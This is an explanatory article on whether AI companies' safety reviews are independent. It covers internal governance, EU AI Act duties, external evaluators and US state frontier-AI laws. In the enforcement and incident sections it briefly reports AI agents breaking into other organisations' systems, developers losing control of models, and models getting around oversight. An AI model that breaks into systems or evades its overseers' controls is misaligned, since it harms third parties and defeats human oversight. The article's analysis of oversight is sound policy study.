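# Independence of safety review when the same company builds and deploys an AI model

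## Who reviews an AI model when one company builds and sells it

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, someone has to judge whether the model could do serious harm, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer systems. At most leading AI companies, employees of the company that trained the model make that judgment, and the company then sells access to the model or uses it internally. Independence of safety review is the degree to which the people who assess a model are free from the influence of those who want to finish and sell it.

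A company that both develops and deploys a model is an *integrated firm*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the best-known examples. In *self-review*, the company's own employees assess the model's risks. This is attractive because the builders know the model better than anyone and can test it long before an outsider could. But a finding of danger delays a product that the reviewer's employer depends on, and the value of the reviewer's own shares often depends on it too.

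The assessment has two sides. *Development-side assessment* covers the risks a model poses while the company trains it, tests it and uses it internally. A thief might copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or the model might misbehave while it has access to the company's systems. *Deployment-side assessment* covers the risks once customers or the public can use the model, which come mostly from what those people do with it. Safeguards that work on one side do not always work on the other. For example, a filter on customers' requests does not restrain an engineer who works with the unfiltered model.

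### One model from training to release

OpenAI has published enough about its procedure for an outsider to follow a model through it. The company's rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*, which reached its second version in April 2025. This is a *safety framework*, a published document in which a company explains how it assesses severe risks and what it does at each level of risk. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, meant to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

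Research teams train the model and save versions of it, called checkpoints, as they go. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff examine checkpoints after post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a usable one, to see whether the model has gained enough ability to need a full assessment. OpenAI commits to less in its newer framework, which says risk assessment "may take place" during development. But if a model still in development reaches the threshold OpenAI calls "Critical", the company requires safeguards immediately, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but does not say who approves it.

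Before a release, OpenAI employees then run automated evaluations as a proxy for dangers that are hard to test directly, and compare the scores with levels they set beforehand. Some of these tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has one. So OpenAI adds other evidence, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, and sometimes *external evaluation*, in which people outside the company run tests or review the company's own. The final decision is a "holistic judgment". OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later get out of it. As a precaution, it has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when its staff could not rule that out, though the same staff decide when they can rule it out.

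Employees often start using a model for their own work, such as writing code or running experiments, before any release. This *internal deployment* falls on the development side, and the published rules cover it less fully. OpenAI applies its newer framework to models it has released, but to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Google requires its safeguards against misuse before an external release but not before internal use. For models that can do a large share of AI research themselves, it also requires safeguards before any internal deployment it considers high-risk. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, conclude that current external reviews largely leave out the risks of internal use before release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that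 campaigns on AI risk, asked companies whether outside safety tests had finished before staff began using a model widely. The answers ranged from "before" to "after", and one company answered "partial".

OpenAI is the most specific about how it decides to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The people assigned for their expertise therefore advise the executives responsible for the company's revenue, who make the decision. If the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, the company holds the model back until it has added more safeguards. It also records why it accepted the remaining risk and what would undermine that reasoning. It may ask outside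 experts for their opinion but does not commit to doing so. Google can skip the full assessment for small releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

After release, the company now has evidence of how people use the model. OpenAI looks for abuse through automated detection, human reviewers and investigations, and it takes reports from users, employees, regulators and the press. Its response teams investigate incidents, and the company then decides whether the law requires it to report them. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the risk report it keeps under European rules. There are exceptions, such as when it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

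At each of these steps, one employee assesses and another decides, with the board above them. When one firm builds the model and another, such as a bank, puts it into a product for customers, the bank's risk staff have their own employer and their own reputation to protect. They can ask for test results, run their own tests and reject the model, in which case the bank loses a supplier rather than years of investment in training. The builder also has to document its evidence well enough to satisfy an outsider. But the bank usually cannot inspect the training or earlier checkpoints, and it may lack people who could interpret them. It also starts its review after the builder's employees have already been using the model, and it has its own commercial interest in launching a product. Splitting the work between two firms therefore makes the reviewer more independent but less informed, and does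 not guarantee a good review. Many arrangements fall between these two cases, since integrated firms also supply other businesses, and Microsoft and OpenAI have shared a joint safety board.

### Four things "independent" can mean

People who call a reviewer independent may mean any of four things. The first is that the reviewer reports to someone other than the head of the team that built the model, ideally to the board. The second is that the reviewer's bonus, shares and next job do not depend on the launch. The third is that the reviewer is free to choose what to test, and the fourth is that the reviewer has access to all the evidence, including the failed tests and the model without its safeguards.

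The internal audit profession has tried hardest to write such conditions down. *Internal audit* is a unit inside a company that checks its risk management and reports to the board as well as to management. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, bases the unit's independence on accountability to the board, unrestricted access to people and data, and freedom from interference in planning the work. Those conditions match three of the four meanings but leave out pay.

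The IIA came closer to addressing the problem with pay in a draft revision of its guidance, circulated in early 2026. According to a comment letter from the Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an association of corporate secretaries and company lawyers, the draft listed protection from retaliation among the "essential elements" of independence, along with reporting relationships, authority over scope and unrestricted access to information. This would protect auditors who speak up from punishment, but auditors who own shares could still gain by keeping quiet.

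The letter also objected that a unit lacking one or more of the elements could still be independent enough, and asked the IIA to have companies view them "holistically". The group that sent it has members who would have to follow a stricter rule, so the objection deserves some care. The letter is right that companies differ, and that auditors commonly report to a board committee on substance but to a senior manager on administrative matters. But the elements do not substitute for one another very well. For example, access to the chair of the board does not help a reviewer who never sees the failed tests.

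Reviewers can also have different levels of access. Gomez and colleagues distinguish structural information (policies, organisation charts), procedural information (internal reports, designs of controls), operational information (interviews, incident records) and technical information (test results, logs, code). A reviewer with structural information can confirm that a safety committee exists, but needs technical information to find out whether the test the committee relied on was any good.

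Typical arrangements look roughly like this, though any given company may differ:

| Reviewer | Separate reporting line | Separate pay and career | Free choice of tests | Full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester on the team that built the model | No | No | Often | Yes |
| Risk team under the chief executive | Partly | No | Partly | Only what developers pass on |
| Internal auditor | Yes, to the board | Partly | Yes, within a plan the board approves | Yes, in principle |
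| Outside evaluator whom the company hires | Yes | Partly, as the next contract depends on the client | Within the contract | Usually limited |

No row has a plain "yes" in all four columns, and the tester whose position is not independent has the best access to the model.

### The three lines model

Companies in other industries have a standard way of combining such reviewers, called the *three lines model*. It divides risk work between the people who run an activity, the people who monitor its risks, and the internal auditors who check both. Its origins are unclear, but according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), it probably took shape around the turn of the century and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation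 followed it.

The board sits above the lines, decides how much risk the organisation will take and delegates the running of the business to management. The first line consists of the people who make and deliver the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance or security who help, monitor and challenge the first line. Both lines are part of management, so the IIA says that those in second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines.

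Internal audit is the third line. It provides *assurance*, a reasoned statement to a board or regulator that controls exist and work, made by someone who does not run them. The board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and its budget, and meets the chief auditor without management present. Auditors must also decline to give assurance on activities they run or recently ran. The IIA replaced its position paper in July 2026 with a new statement, which keeps this core structure according to the summary by Mims (2026), *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. The institute repeats on its *Statements of Position* page that a chief auditor who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards.

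Schuett applies the three lines model to an AI company. The first line runs from the leads of individual research projects up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. The second line is the risk management team, probably with a chief risk officer accountable for the risk management process, and the legal and compliance team, which answers to a chief compliance or legal officer. The third line is internal audit, which can also commission outside auditors or red teams.

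Suppose a tester finds that a new model gives unexpectedly good advice on growing a pathogen. The research lead, in the first line, has the model trained to refuse such questions and writes up the fix. The risk team asks whether the test was hard enough and whether a determined user could get around the refusals. The internal auditor asks whether anybody reran the test after the fix, whether the result reached the executive who approved the release, and whether the release could have gone ahead without that result, then reports the answers to the board.

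OpenAI's bodies fit this scheme only loosely. The Safety Advisory Group does second-line work, but its members are company leaders from several functions, and some of them may run first-line work. The leaders who make the decisions are management, and the Safety and Security Committee is part of the board. None of the three is an internal audit unit. Schuett found in 2022 that medium-sized AI labs usually had no such unit, and Gomez and colleagues, among others, have since proposed designs for one.

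Schuett summarises several criticisms of the three lines of defence model. Critics say that first-line staff earn more by taking risks than by avoiding them, and that second-line staff are too close to them, often know less about the work, and may not realise that they see only what the first line shows them. A company can also come to rely on having several layers of control, so that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett sees these as reasons to implement the model well rather than drop it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The second line's lack of knowledge is probably a bigger problem in AI, because many of the people able to judge a dangerous-capability test build models themselves.

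### How much a second review adds

A little arithmetic helps to explain why the number of reviews matters less than how they differ. Suppose that each of two reviews misses a given danger with probability p, and that their errors have correlation r, where r = 0 means the errors are unrelated and r = 1 means that both reviews always miss the same things. Score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each score then has mean p and variance p(1−p), and the two scores have covariance r·p(1−p). The probability that both reviews miss is the mean of the product of the scores, which is the product of the means plus the covariance:

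p² + r·p(1−p)

In an invented example, each review misses 20% of dangerous models (p = 0.2). Both reviews miss 4% if their errors are unrelated, and 16.8% if the errors have a correlation of r = 0.8. Out of 1,000 dangerous models, the first review lets 200 through. The second then stops 160 of those if the errors are unrelated, but only 32 if r = 0.8. In practice, r would be especially hard to measure, since a company would need a record of the dangers that both of its reviews missed.

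A weaker reviewer with different blind spots can therefore be more useful than a strong one with the same blind spots as the first reviewer. If the weaker reviewer missed half of all dangers, independently of the first, the pair would miss 10%, compared with 16.8% for the pair with shared blind spots. With independent errors, the second reviewer could miss up to 84% of dangers before the pair did worse than 16.8%.

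The value of r rises when both teams run the same tests, read the same summary of the results, or want the same launch date. A separate reporting line and separate pay make the reviewers less likely to want the same launch date, but they don't change the tests. Even an outside firm with its own managers and payroll will miss what the company missed if it works entirely from the company's results and the company's test is too easy.

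## What European rules require and when a company may evaluate its own model

European Union law sets out what the developer of an advanced AI model must assess, but not who must carry out the assessment. The rules on who may do it come mostly from a voluntary code. Under the code, a company usually needs outside evaluators before it releases a new leading model, but its own employees can do nearly everything else.

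### The duties in Article 55

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules on models to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many different tasks. A systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm in the EU, for instance through a biological weapon or a loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In a statement that accompanies the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules.

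Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model has four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
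- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack

Article 55 does not require an outsider for any of the four duties it imposes. Recital 114, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, mentions both internal and independent external testing. Under the Act alone, a company could probably have its own employees do all the work, as long as the Commission found it good enough.

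### A voluntary way to comply

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is more specific. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission has confirmed that companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Many signatories are too small to have a model with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter has little practical effect on them.

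A company that does not sign the Code of Practice must still meet the four duties. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, it has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states at the outset that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance either.

The duty to bring in outside evaluators is in the Code, not the Act. Meta, for example, could therefore argue that tests by its own staff are adequate, and the Commission would have to decide whether it agreed. OpenAI could make the same argument, but its case would be weaker because it has already agreed to outside evaluation.

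### Who is responsible for risk inside the company

The Safety and Security chapter divides responsibility into four roles, which closely follow the three lines model and the board above it.

The *risk owners* are executives who also run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage the risks, the safeguards and the response to serious incidents, and can delegate some of this work to managers of particular products or research areas.

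*Support and monitoring*, which includes conducting risk assessments, goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer. This person "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities" that may produce the risk. This is the clearest separation Samwald and colleagues ask for inside a company. But, like everyone in the second line, this person is still part of management.

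Someone such as a head of internal audit is responsible for *assurance*, which means telling the board whether the company's processes are adequate. An internal audit function "or equivalent" supports this person, along with outside auditors "as appropriate". A committee of the board or another "suitable independent body" is responsible for *oversight*.

A company may therefore staff three of the four roles entirely with its own employees. The fourth, oversight, belongs to the board, but the Code does not bar executives from sitting on the committee. It also doesn't define what makes an oversight body independent, although it defines independence for outside evaluators.

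A company that adopts all of these arrangements, as appropriate for its risks, counts as having met the rule, but another structure could also meet it. The Code lists internal audit functions as possible providers of assurance only "if available". OpenAI does not include an internal audit unit among the bodies it has described publicly, but it could try to show that it has an equivalent.

The Code is weaker on pay. It lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking only as an example of a healthy risk culture, alongside staff surveys and protection for employees who report problems to the authorities. A company could give its safety staff shares that rise in value with every launch and still satisfy the rule on roles.

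The company also makes the final decision. It may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but it writes the criteria itself. It then explains to the AI Office, in a *Model Report*, why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Their findings can't block a release. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days after that if it first provides an interim one, so the AI Office may receive the full evidence when customers are already using the model.

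### When outsiders must evaluate the model

Appendix 3.5 of the chapter sets the main limit on self-review. It requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. This testing is part of the full assessment that a company completes before it puts a model on the market.

To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the company financially, operationally or in its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The Code does not specify when a paid contract becomes financial dependence. A small testing firm that gets most of its income from one AI company should presumably fail, while a university group with a single modest contract might pass. The AI Office has since held a workshop on evaluator independence and published a report, the European Commission's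 *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. The company must give the evaluator adequate access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the risk, access can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activations (the numbers it computes while it works) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the evaluator's test questions and results without the evaluator's permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

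These terms leave a lot to negotiation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, and that the Code does not specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. The chapter gives examples, but the company still chooses which ones suit a particular test.

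A company can skip the outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, though it must establish several things to qualify.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published, or have passed the full assessment and been covered in a report to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the company built it. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

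The company then compares the new model with the reference model. It must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error, though the company may disregard small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. It must include its justification in the Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the work it skipped.

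The comparison applies to one risk at a time. Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model and now wants to release a smaller one. The small model is no better than the large one at biology but is better at breaking into computers. Outsiders would have to test its hacking abilities, but the company could rely on its own staff to test its biology abilities.

This exemption is reasonable for small models, and a company should find it hard to use for a new model that clearly outperforms its predecessors. Still, the company's own employees make the comparison. If the reference model was on the market before July 2025, it may never have had an outside evaluation. The Code also seems to let a company use an exempt model as the reference for the next one, provided it completed the rest of the assessment. Several small gains could then add up to a large one that no outsider has tested.

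The other exemption applies if the company tried to appoint qualified evaluators and failed. The company must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it found. It must then explain in the Model Report how it met these conditions, and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A company that opens a call for evaluators for 20 business days and then gives them another 20 needs about eight weeks before release, plus time to agree on a contract. That is a long time for a company competing to release first. The company also judges whether applicants are qualified and sets many of the security terms, so it could unintentionally end up with no evaluator. The Commission can check the company's explanation, but the company does not need prior approval to use the exemption.

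After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. An integrated firm must also monitor its model inside its own products.

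### What the Commission can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their availability, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

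The European Commission can review a model itself or appoint others to do so, and the company does not control the review. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how. The Commission may require access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

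The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work. When it judges their independence, it considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contract with the company or another AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. These criteria are more concrete than the Code's definition. For example, an evaluator whom OpenAI hired in the spring might be independent enough for Appendix 3.5, but the Commission would have to consider that contract before appointing the same evaluator in the autumn.

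The Commission had few people for this at the start. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. In their statement on the European Commission's chapter, the experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. A unit of 36 probably has to rely on the companies' reports most of the time and keep its own evaluations for cases where something already looks wrong.

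The AI Office has begun enforcement with formal requests for information. It sent the first on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

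Two of the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. According to Constantin, who cites Euronews, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. On 9 October the European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). No fine, restriction or recall appears to have become public by early December 2026.

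### Models that stay inside the company

These investigations may depend on whether Article 55 covers a model the company has never released. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats them as a test of the Act's limits. OpenAI says an internal research model was the main cause of its July incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that the reporting duty may not have applied, because the duties start once a model is on the market.

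The narrow reading has a strong basis in the Act. Article 2(8), as published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes a similar exclusion in the definition of a general-purpose model. Under Article 3, a company can put a system "into service" by using it itself, but only if that use is in the EU, and most of the leading companies do most of their work in the United States.

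The broad reading starts from Article 55, which includes risks from "development" and from "use". If the duties began only on release, it would be odd to list development separately. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also supports this reading, because it states that providers must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include the company's own use, and ask for risk management throughout a model's life, including before release.

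Someone who reads the rules more narrowly can accept most of this. On that reading, the word "development" still has a purpose, because if a company later sells the model, its assessment before release has to cover the risks that arose during development. Recital 97 gives some support to both readings. It excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

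The narrow reading seems stronger for a model that never leaves testing, and the broad reading for an internal version of a model already on sale. The Code treats versions with different training or fewer safeguards as the same model, so a company could not escape its commitments by keeping the unfiltered version for its staff. The hardest case is an unreleased model that employees use every day to write code or run experiments, because this use goes beyond testing but the model is not on the market. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have settled the question.

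Under either reading, the company's own staff can review most internal deployment alone. Even on the broad reading, a signatory has to run only "lighter-touch" evaluations during development, and these do not have to follow the rules on outside evaluators. The signatory must do the full assessment before release, or earlier if the lighter evaluations give it reason to.

### High-risk systems

The Act allows self-assessment more explicitly in its rules for *high-risk AI systems*. These are products and services for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. Under Article 43, the providers of most such systems check their own compliance with the law. They verify their quality management and technical documentation, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the system, without needing an outside body's approval.

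However, providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside body to assess their systems unless they have fully applied recognised standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows those products' existing assessment procedures, which often involve an outside body.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by purpose, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An integrated firm could eventually fall under both sets of rules. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the Code would normally require outsiders to test the model, but OpenAI could itself certify the tool.

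| Duty | Can the company's own staff satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model (Article 55) | Probably yes under the Act; the Code adds outside evaluators |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55) | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Yes |
| Secure the model (Article 55) | Yes, but the Code asks for outside reviews if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Own the risk (Code) | Yes, the executives who run research or products |
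| Monitor the risk (Code) | Yes, an executive who does not run them |
| Give the board assurance (Code) | Yes, with outside assurance "as appropriate" |
| Oversee risk management (Code) | Only as members of a board committee or other independent body |
| External evaluation before release (Code) | No, unless one of the two exemptions applies |
| Outside access after release (Code) | No, unless the model is similarly safe |
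| Check conformity of a high-risk system (Article 43) | Usually yes, once the duties apply |

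## What American laws and the White House accord require

In the United States, the rules on advanced AI models come mostly from the states. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's starts in January 2027, and Illinois passed one in July 2026 that takes full effect in 2028. All three require large companies to publish how they review their own models, but only Illinois will require them to hire an outside auditor. In September 2026, the heads of six companies promised the White House that their companies would hire outside auditors, but the companies face no penalty if they don't.

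### What California makes companies disclose

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

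The law covers *catastrophic risk*, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Harm that builds up over many small incidents doesn't count. The harm must also come from the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

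A large developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a safety framework, covering ten subjects. Four of them bear on who reviews the model:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards
- what internal governance makes sure that staff follow the framework
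- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each of these four subjects, but sets no minimum for any of them. A committee of executives that includes the head of product would probably qualify as internal governance. SB 53 doesn't mention a separate risk officer, an internal audit unit or a board committee, though the European Code of Practice includes all three. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), describes the item on third parties as "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A company that seldom uses third parties could presumably say so and still comply.

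SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the attorney general can sue those that don't for up to $1 million per violation. This is an improvement, because the frameworks used to be voluntary. But the law also rewards vague drafting. OpenAI, for example, writes that risk assessment "may take place" during development, which is much harder to violate than a promise of outside tests for every model. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can still remove a strict promise if it explains why.

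By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. Readers may learn from this that no outsider tested the model, but possibly not until the day of release. The state does not have to approve anything.

Under SB 53, a company doesn't have to publish a report when its own staff start using a new model, because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Instead, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 is clearer about internal use than EU law, where it is still unsettled whether Article 55 covers a model that the company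 never releases. But SB 53 gives the office no right to see the tests behind the company's summary or to run its own.

Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Under the law's narrow definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. When a model breaks into another organisation's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and nobody is hurt, the company probably has to report it only if the damage reaches the catastrophic level, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The company's own staff first judge whether an incident meets these conditions.

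SB 53 supports reviewers' independence mainly through its whistleblower rules. They protect employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes most people who do self-review. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. A tester whose manager suppresses a result therefore has a legal way to reach the board, although testers who own shares still have a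 financial reason not to use it.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They bring the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

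The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's ten subjects almost word for word and requires no audit either. It is stricter in small ways. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, report critical incidents within 72 hours, and get the state's agreement to send its summaries on internal use less often than every three months. But the act has no section on whistleblowers.

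The larger difference may be the regulator. New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The large developers pay for the office, which can write rules. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as requirements to report what a company learned after an incident. Because that power concerns information, the office probably couldn't use it to require outside audits.

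### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Latham & Watkins call the first American law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), though Latham & Watkins give the date as 7 July. Most of the act copies California's law. Large developers must register with the state from 1 January 2027, and must publish a framework and hire an auditor from 1 January 2028.

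| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (registration); 1 January 2028 (framework and audit) |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, unless the state agrees otherwise | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
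| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it, and is far less than the European Commission can impose.

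The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check each year whether the company has complied with Section 10, which contains the duties on frameworks, release reports and internal use. Because Section 10 obliges the company to follow its own framework, the auditor has to compare the staff's actions with the framework's commitments. The audit report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority.

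Suppose a company's framework promises a test of biological knowledge before each release and sets the score at which it will add safeguards. The auditor can find out whether staff ran the test, whether the result reached the executive who approved the release, and whether the safeguards were in place. The company may have complied even if the test was too easy. Section 10 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could reasonably argue that checking compliance with that rule means asking whether the evidence supports the company's account of the risk. But the main finding the act requires is whether the company "substantially complied", and a cautious auditor will probably limit the audit to that question.

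The audit covers internal use, which the European Code leaves almost entirely to the company's own staff. But it happens only once a year, and no release has to wait for it, so a company could release several models between audits. The first published reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

To keep the auditor independent, the act bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must disclose conflicts of interest. But the company picks the auditor and pays the fee, an arrangement researchers have tested in experiments on other industries. The act sets no limit on how long one auditor can serve and requires no waiting period before an auditor takes a job with the company. It also doesn't define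 "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count.

The auditor has better access than in most voluntary arrangements, and gets everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. But the company can require the auditor to read this material on the premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect valuable secrets from theft, but they also make it harder for the auditor to document a finding that the company disputes.

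The company publishes the report with redactions within 30 days of receiving it. State officials may see little more than the public does, because the act gives them access on request to a report "with redactions", although another clause implies that they might hold an unredacted copy. If the company hires no auditor, the attorney general can seek a penalty.

Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the act demands. Audit firms could easily come to depend on their clients if there are only a few of each.

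### California's laws on auditors

California has started by setting rules for auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026.

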